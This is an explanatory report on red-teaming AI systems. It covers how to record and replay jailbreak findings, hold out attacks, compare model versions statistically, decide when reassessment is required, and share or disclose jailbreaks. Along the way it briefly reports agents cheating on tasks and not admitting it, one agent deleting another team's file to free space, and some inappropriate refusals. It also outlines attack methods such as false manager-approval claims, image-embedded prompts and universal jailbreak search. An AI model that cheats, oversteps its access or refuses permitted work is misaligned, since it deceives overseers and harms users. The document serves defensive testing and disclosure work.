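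Severity grades should be recorded with a date because they can change. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak's grade can fall as attackers' other tools improve. It can also rise when the model is more capable, because the same jailbreak may then be far more useful to an attacker.

Developers can also bring back the same human testers. Some of the biologists who rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help an attacker had also rated Mythos 5, and they judged the new model equal or lower. Having the same people rate both models reduces the risk that a difference in ratings reflects only how strict the raters were. That risk can be large. In the chemistry ratings, two experts put Mythos 5.1 level with Mythos 5, while a third gave it zero out of four.

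### What to record about each finding

Suppose one of the restaurant chain's testers gets a forbidden refund by claiming that a manager has approved it. A note that "the assistant paid a refund when the customer mentioned a manager" is enough to start a repair, but not to test the next version. A reusable record would look like this:

| What to record | The chain's entry | Use on the next version |
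|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | All nine messages, every reply and every use of the refund tool | Repeating the attack exactly |
| Configuration | Prompt version 14, filters on, $50 refund limit, all model settings | Setting up a comparable target |
| Checkpoint | The exact version name and date, not a general name that the provider can reassign | Running the old version again |
| Number of tries | 20 tries, 6 refunds | Telling a real change from luck |
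| Raw verdicts | Program: refund paid. Judge model: claim refused. Manager: refund forbidden | Scoring the attack again under a new rule |
| Fix applied | Retraining on 500 variations, with a list of the variations kept out | Knowing which attacks can still serve as a test |

The number of tries matters because this attack worked only 30% of the time on the old version. If the chain tries it once on the new version and it fails, that is little evidence of improvement, since it also failed 70% of the time before. If the new version were just as vulnerable, 20 tries in a row would all fail less than once in 1,000 times (0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008).

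Keeping the raw verdicts lets someone correct a judge's mistake later. *GPT-Red* reports that when OpenAI replayed people's contest attacks on GPT-5.6, the scoring recorded one success, but a person who read the case found that the scoring was wrong.

Long conversations are harder to replay than single messages. The tester's third message answers the assistant's second reply, so if a new version replies differently, the stored third message may no longer make sense. Testers should therefore record what they were trying to do at each step, as well as the text, so that another person or an attacker model can continue the conversation with the same aims. The continued conversation should count as a new attack, not a replay.

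The record should cover failed attacks too, so that a later replay isn't limited to attacks that may have succeeded by luck.

Large developers may have to keep such records anyway. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, requires signatories to document their tests and safeguards and to keep the documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of input and output from each relevant test. Random selection stops a developer from showing only its best examples, though five samples would seldom include a rare failure.

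### Turning a person's finding into an automated test

In November 2024, OpenAI described how it reuses what human testers find. After a campaign, it decides whether each example breaks an existing policy, is allowed, or requires a new policy. It then checks the quality of the data and uses it to build automated tests it can repeat on later versions. OpenAI had recently followed this approach with its o1 models. Outside testers had tried to jailbreak them and asked for help planning real-world attacks, among other things.

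The decision about policy has to come first, because an automated test needs a right answer. Suppose a tester finds that the chain's assistant answers correctly when asked whether the chicken dish contains nuts, but wrongly when asked about the sauce that comes with it. The conversion might go as follows:

1. The kitchen confirms that the answer was wrong, and a manager rules that any wrong answer about allergens is a failure.
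2. The testers write 40 questions about sauces and side dishes that contain nuts, with answers from the kitchen.
3. They write 40 similar questions about food without nuts, so that an assistant can't pass by calling everything dangerous.
4. A program asks each question five times whenever the model, prompt or menu changes, and compares the 400 replies with the kitchen's answers.

The automated test is cheap and consistent, but it covers less than the human testing it came from. The tester noticed a mistake that nobody had told her to look for, while the program can only check for that kind of mistake. OpenAI concedes that red teaming captures risks at one moment and that those risks may change as models develop. It also expects that people will need more specialist knowledge to judge answers as models become more capable. The chain faces a simpler version of this problem if a supplier changes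 a recipe and nobody tells the testers, because the program will then start marking correct answers as wrong.

### Attacks kept out of training

Once a developer has trained a model on an attack, that attack can't show how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore keep some attacks out of training. The simplest method is to choose them at random, but this often makes the test too easy. If the chain's developer has 1,000 refund attacks, many of them rewordings of one another, and trains the model on a random half, almost every attack in the other half will closely resemble one used in training, so a model that has merely learned the wording will do well.

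For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used three stricter methods, which *GPT-Red* describes:

- **By strength.** OpenAI tried a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times on a defender model and ranked them by how often they worked. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **By dataset.** In each broad area, such as web search, it kept one whole dataset out of training. The held-out dataset had its own tasks and scenarios.
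- **By domain.** It kept out all agentic coding tasks, in which the model edits files and uses other tools to write software.

The split by strength shows whether training against weaker attacks prepares a model for stronger ones. Holding out datasets shows whether the training works in unfamiliar situations, and holding out coding shows whether it works in a different kind of job. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the attacks in all three tests.

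The split by strength has some weaknesses. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both halves, so they may share patterns that another attacker's would not. The ranking also depends on luck when each attack gets only a few tries. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding on all of its first three tries, so it may look stronger than it is. Readers also cannot treat the remaining failures as the model's true failure rate, because OpenAI acknowledges that ambiguous cases and scoring errors sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%.

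Holding out the strongest attacks also has a drawback, because they are probably the most useful to train on. A developer can add them to training after the test, but then it needs new attacks to test the next version. The chain's developer could do this on a schedule, moving each held-out set into training after one release and having its testers write a replacement.

Held-out attacks can become a less reliable test with repeated use, even if nobody trains on them. If the developer tries ten checkpoints on the same held-out set and releases the one with the best score, it has partly selected for luck on those particular attacks. A second set, used only once on the chosen checkpoint, would give a fairer result.

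### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose the restaurant chain has 500 stored prompts and sends each one once to the old assistant and once to the new assistant. The same judge scores every response.

| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 461 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 20 |

The old version fails on 24 prompts (4.8%) and the new one on 35 (7.0%), a gap of 2.2 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the chain can ignore the 481 prompts on which both versions did the same, because they don't contribute to it. That leaves 19 prompts, 15 that only the new version failed and 4 that only the old one failed.

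If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each of these 19 prompts would be as likely to break one version as the other, like a coin toss. The exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

*p* = 2 × [C(19,15) + C(19,16) + C(19,17) + C(19,18) + C(19,19)] ÷ 2¹⁹

Here C(19,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 prompts out of 19. The sum in brackets is 5,036 and 2¹⁹ is 524,288, so *p* is about 0.02. Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about once in 50 comparisons, so this result is fairly good evidence that the new version is worse on these prompts. The size of the gap is less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.9 points.

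Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. If the chain had compared only the total failures, 24 out of 500 and 35 out of 500, *p* would have been about 0.14, and the chain might have dismissed the difference. This is another reason to store the result for each prompt and not just the overall rate.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 15 prompts that broke only the new version are rewordings of five ideas, and the 4 that broke only the old version are rewordings of two others. Counting ideas instead of prompts gives a split of five to two and a *p* of about 0.45, which is no evidence of a difference. The right value probably lies between this and the original figure, because rewordings are related but not identical.

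The chain should also have someone read the 19 pairs of responses without knowing which version wrote which. That takes an hour or two and would show whether the judge had misread the new version's style. A count also doesn't measure severity. If the 15 new failures revealed part of the sauce recipe and the 4 old ones gave wrong allergy advice, the new version may well be safer.

The comparison also doesn't measure how well either version would resist new attacks. The chain's developer had probably repaired the old version against many of these 500 prompts, so the old version has an advantage on them that it wouldn't have against a new kind of fraud. The new version might have lost some of those repairs and still be harder to defraud in general. The opposite can also happen. Google's Gemma 3 resisted old attacks but was easier to break with new ones. The chain should therefore treat the 15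 new failures as faults to fix, and then give its testers equal time to try new attacks on each version.

### When an old assessment may stand

The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

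Under the code, developers run quick tests, which can be automated, at points they choose and justify in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They carry out a full assessment before a model first goes on the market, and must repeat it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the risk. The European Commission's examples of such grounds include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a serious incident involving a similar model.

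Better test methods are also on that list, so an assessment can expire even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, so a developer that had accepted a risk after testing with weaker attackers would have good reason to reassess it.

If the developer itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model, but it doesn't have to repeat the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

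A developer can skip much of this work for a model that is close to one it has already assessed. An earlier draft of the code called these "safely derived models", a term that survives in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. The final text calls them "similarly safe or safer models". To qualify for a particular risk, a model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
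2. The new model scores no higher than the assessed model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The clause works best for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra work to do for them. The clause will usually be harder to apply to a successor, because most new versions score higher than the old ones.

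The third condition is the weak point for red-team testing. The benchmarks in the second condition measure what a model can do, not how easily someone can jailbreak it. The conditions therefore cover jailbreak resistance only through differences the developer knows of, and a developer that hasn't repeated its jailbreak tests may not know of any. SecureBio's DNA-screening tests, for example, revealed a loss of refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra that no test of general ability would have shown. The code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but briefly replaying old attacks and searching for new ones would provide much better evidence.

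Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets a higher threshold for a new analysis. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses a newly released model separately only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The most capable of those models may not be the new model's predecessor.

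In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5 and based its assessment of alignment risk partly on the earlier one for Fable 5. Relying on an overall comparison saves work, but testers can miss a gain in one skill. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute rated Opus 5 about level with Mythos 5 at network hacking.

Anthropic often tests more than this policy requires. For example, it repeated its expert red teaming on Mythos 5.1, though it says it may skip its most laborious studies for models that don't advance the frontier. A separate framework covers its legal duties in the EU and California.

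The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model. It also covers smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability, and changes in how OpenAI offers a model that mean the existing reports on its abilities or safeguards no longer apply. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model first reaches outside users. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

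California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Frontier model developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

### A point release, a new modality and a changed classifier

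To show how the rules differ, the table applies the wording of each to three kinds of change: a point release, such as Fable 5 to Fable 5.1; a new modality, such as reading images; and a new classifier around an otherwise unchanged model. A regulator might read some of the rules differently.

| Rule | Point release | New modality | Changed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Full assessment if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Usually a full assessment, since abilities and routes of attack change | New assessment if the case relied on the old classifier and the new one may be weaker |
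| Anthropic's policy | Separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than all those analysed | Same threshold | No separate analysis; the next regular report covers it |
| OpenAI's framework | Covered if the gain in ability is unexpectedly large | Covered if existing reports no longer apply | Covered if the report on safeguards no longer applies |
| Google DeepMind's framework | New assessment after a material gain in performance | New assessment if it adds a meaningful capability | Not a trigger by itself |
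| California's SB 53 | New report if the developer considers the change substantial | Probably a new report | Probably none, since the model is unchanged |

Every rule depends on a word such as "material", "significant" or "substantial", and the developer is usually the first to decide whether that word applies. This gives the developer some room to avoid expensive work before a launch. A developer could make these decisions easier to check by publishing a numerical limit in advance, such as the largest rise in successful attacks it will accept without a full retest.

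None of these rules sets a testing schedule for the restaurant chain, which only rents its model. The chain can set its own schedule by checking which part of the system each test measured and whether that part has changed.

A point release changes the model's weights, so any test of the model's behaviour may give a different result. The chain should replay its stored attacks, repeat the allergy questions and give its testers a few days to search for new attacks on the new version. If the replay or the search reveals a serious new kind of failure, the chain should run the whole campaign again. It doesn't need to repeat tests that don't involve the model. For example, if the payment system itself blocks refunds above $50, it will do so whichever model sends the request.

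If the assistant starts accepting photos, repeating the text attacks will show whether the change damaged its existing behaviour, but not whether it handles images safely. Microsoft found that a model may refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in an image. The chain's testers should put their stored attacks into pictures of receipts and menus. They also need to look for new harms that no list of text attacks would contain, such as a forged photo of a spoiled meal.

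When only a classifier changes, testers can reuse the old results for the model alone, including those on what it could do without safeguards. They should repeat the tests of the whole product, using both harmful and harmless requests. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the model's knowledge of biology stayed the same, so repeating the ability tests would have added little.

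If the new classifier is stricter than the old one, the harmless requests are the most important tests to repeat, because replaying attacks won't show which honest customers it wrongly blocks.

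## Sharing results between teams, companies and governments

A red-team finding is useful to anyone who can act on it, including the engineers who repair the model, other companies whose models have the same weakness, and governments. But the details can help attackers, and a published attack is much less useful as a test once developers have trained on it. Testers therefore usually share less detail with recipients further removed from the company.

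### Between teams in one company

The people who repair a model need nearly all the test results, such as the full record of each attack on the restaurant chain's refund assistant. The testers should still keep held-out attacks from anyone who trains the model. If an attack got the model to give dangerous biological information, the engineers need to know which safeguard failed, but only the experts who judge the answer need to read it.

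Teams working on other models can use the finding too. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak into a reusable template and adding it to later tests. The chain's managers need to know only what went wrong, how often, how much harm it could do and when someone will fix it.

### To the public in system cards

System cards mostly contain summaries. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight release documents from four developers and asked whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release. Meta's report on Muse Spark did well because it described the risk before and after safeguards. In its card for o1, OpenAI warned that its tests showed only a lower limit on the risk and that the final model might perform differently from the one tested. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o rated the overall risk "medium". Readers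 can easily remember that label without knowing how the company arrived at it.

Outsiders may be unable to repeat even a detailed result. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, each company reported how well its new model resisted jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer counted | Hacking tasks that an automated attacker completed | Requests that the model refused |
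| Result | 5.4% completed | 91.5% refused |
| Earlier model on the same test | 56.6% completed (Opus 4.8) | 59% refused (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| What an outsider would need to repeat it | Anthropic's tasks and its helpful-only attacker model | OpenAI's jailbreak requests and its judge |

Each model did much better than an earlier one from the same company. But Fable 5's 5.4% can't be compared directly with the 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's attacker could spend hundreds of turns on a task and had to finish it, while the GPT-6 Astra figure counts any reply that wasn't a refusal, even one that would be useless to a hacker.

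Developers also choose which outside findings to include. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI commits to reporting outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

### Between companies

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so companies have good reason to warn each other. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that it shares threat intelligence (information about attempts to misuse its models) with industry, governments and civil society. A company can describe such an attempt to a competitor without passing on any dangerous answers.

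The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask for public figures on how much the members use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether companies exchange a few jailbreaks a year or hundreds.

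In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal tests on the other's public models. They exchanged results before publishing them in August, to reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a user could persuade a model to ignore its standing instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI (2025) cautioned that the test used conversations its human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Replaying them on Claude could easily have missed weaknesses that only Claude had.

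OpenAI ran a jailbreak test that disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read the responses concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated judge. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to exclude families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused, which the judge counted as a success. Opus 4 instead listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, which the judge counted as a failure. The judge made such mistakes more often with Claude than with OpenAI's models, so a company that borrows another's test should also compare the judge's scores with human ones.

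The Claude models did have one clear weakness that o3 mostly didn't share, which was answering harmful requests reworded as questions about the past.

Anthropic used an AI agent to play users in long simulated conversations. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including ones about drugs and bombs, and that asking directly was usually enough. They found o3 much more resistant, though it refused inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

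Neither company treated the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required OpenAI's private reasoning text, and its tools didn't work with o3-pro. The models were already on sale, so the exercise came too late to influence their release. Its main benefit was a second set of ideas about what to test. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single research team can explore all the useful ideas.

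### To governments and researchers

Government institutes can pass findings to developers in time to affect a release. In 2024, the US and UK institutes ran separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before it released the model, according to NIST. The institutes then published an overview.

Government institutes can compare competing developers without having a product of their own to promote. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results for five frontier models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

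Researchers benefit most when others share the attacks themselves. Ganguli and colleagues released their 2022 attacks, which DeepMind researchers later compared with their own collection. Anthropic has also worked on releasing test materials, including the agent it used in the 2025 exercise. Timm and colleagues based some of their harmful requests on another team's published collection. Publishing the requests without the jailbreaks is a sensible compromise because it lets other researchers test the same harms without giving attackers a working method.

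### Independent public comparisons

The comparisons that developers can't easily make in their own system cards increasingly come from outside organisations. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues used a program to build 1,000 jailbreaks from random combinations of known techniques, and tested them in three stages:

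1. They tried every jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each subject, such as biology or hacking.
2. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests in that subject.
3. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in the subject and called it universal if it reached 75%.

They put the 500 expert-designed jailbreaks through the same stages.

| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, out of 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
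|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one random jailbreak in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, compared with one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a random search finds a universal jailbreak sooner and at lower cost on Grok. For hacking alone, the cost on Grok fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

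The $14,000 is a statistical minimum, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak to price and a search of 1,000 can miss a rare one. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can work much better on well-defended models. By early August, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

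FAR.AI's counts are probably too low even for the attacks it tried. When people labelled 600 responses, they found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology the judge missed about a third, so the same jailbreak would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The judge may miss fewer successes when a jailbreak is very effective, since some jailbreaks did count as universal in biology on an older version of Grok. Still, the fact that FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

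On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. In its chemical weapons test, single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

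Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent freed up space by deleting a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If each scenario had only one variant, 0.8% would be a single run out of 125, so the order of the best models could easily change if the test were repeated. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for a repeat to reverse.

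A company's models can rank very differently on different tests. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The restaurant chain's assistant reads strangers' emails, so the chain should choose its model by the prompt injection results and ignore any overall ranking.

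Gray Swan publishes the data behind its charts but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders can compare the models but have to trust the company's testing. Gray Swan also works with Nvidia on benchmarks, but Nvidia's Nemotron ranked last for prompt injection, which suggests that Gray Swan didn't go easy on its partner's models.

### The dispute over disclosure

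The main argument for telling more people about a jailbreak is that developers can fix it sooner. Other developers can check whether it works on their models, and outsiders can check whether the first developer graded it fairly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models and reports it to one may therefore be unable to warn the other three.

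Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so his organisation could gain from more outside reporting. But the restrictions do exist, and they are much broader than needed to keep a working attack secret until the developer fixes it.

Secrecy is easier to justify before a fix, when publishing an attack would give attackers a working method. Publishing can still be dangerous afterwards, because other models may have the same weakness and nobody can fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Timm and colleagues broke two of the four latest models largely with techniques adapted from public sources. Publication can also make an attack less useful as a test.

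The two sides also disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. In that case, a deadline of a few months would often pass before the model is safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, long secrecy protects the developer's reputation more than the public. Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding with a new classifier within three weeks, which supports their view for narrow fixes.

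Neither argument for secrecy applies to the basic facts. A developer can publish that someone broke its safeguards, how serious the break was and how long the repair took, without describing the attack.

### Delayed disclosure and legal protection

Software companies and security researchers settled a similar dispute with coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, waits an agreed period, often a few months, then publishes. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has passed reports to every affected company and published advisories after the repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for AI, which would notify all affected developers and governments at once and grade every jailbreak on the same scale. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it still depends on developers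 to respond.

FAR.AI delayed publishing some details and withheld others. It sent developers its full leaderboard report before publishing a redacted version, and it offers the full report on request to governments, developers and established security researchers.

OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors also give developers time to fix the problems assessors find before publication and let them request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying publication is reasonable if the delay has a fixed end. But a publication rule can't stop assessors from censoring themselves. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that they have a reason to do so because they hope to get access to the next model.

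Researchers without a contract risk action by the developer, because trying to get harmful output from a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test security in good faith. That promise may not cover jailbreaks, which Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude from their vulnerability programmes.

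In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. That is plausible, but an understaffed safety team could also explain one unanswered email.

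Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closest to what they want. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

### Antitrust worries

Companies that share safety results also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust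 waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The lawsuit is about slowing development, which is very different from exchanging test results. Two restaurant chains help their customers by warning each other about a refund scam, but would harm them by agreeing to stop giving refunds. AI companies can get into trouble in cases between these extremes, such as when a discussion of test results leads to an agreement on when to release the next model.

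Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust waiver, so companies can already do some of this work. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging attacks and fixes, but a joint decision to delay releasing models is much more likely to need a change in the law.

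### A sharing rule for three findings

Suppose the restaurant chain's testers discover that a request for a shopping list reveals the sauce recipe, that a false claim of a manager's approval gets a forbidden refund, and that a reusable jailbreak gets the underlying model to help with biological weapons. The chain could share these three findings as follows.

| | Sauce recipe | Forbidden refund | Help with biological weapons |
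|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the same day | The chain's product team | The product team and the model's developer | The model's developer and a government testing institute |
| Tell next | The developer, in a routine report | Other companies that rent the model, through the developer | Other developers whose models may be vulnerable, through a secure channel |
| Publish | The weakness, once fixed | The general method, after a fix or 90 days, whichever comes first | After a fix: the severity, the models affected and the time taken to fix it |
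| Keep private | The recipe | Customers' details and any held-out attacks | The working prompts and the model's answers |

The 90-day limit applies to the refund trick even if the developer hasn't fixed it, because other companies can protect themselves by requiring staff approval for refunds. Nobody outside the developers can do much about the weapons jailbreak, so publishing the method would mainly help attackers. If the developer doesn't reply within two days, the chain should ask the government institute to contact the developer, and should stop using the model if the institute advises that.
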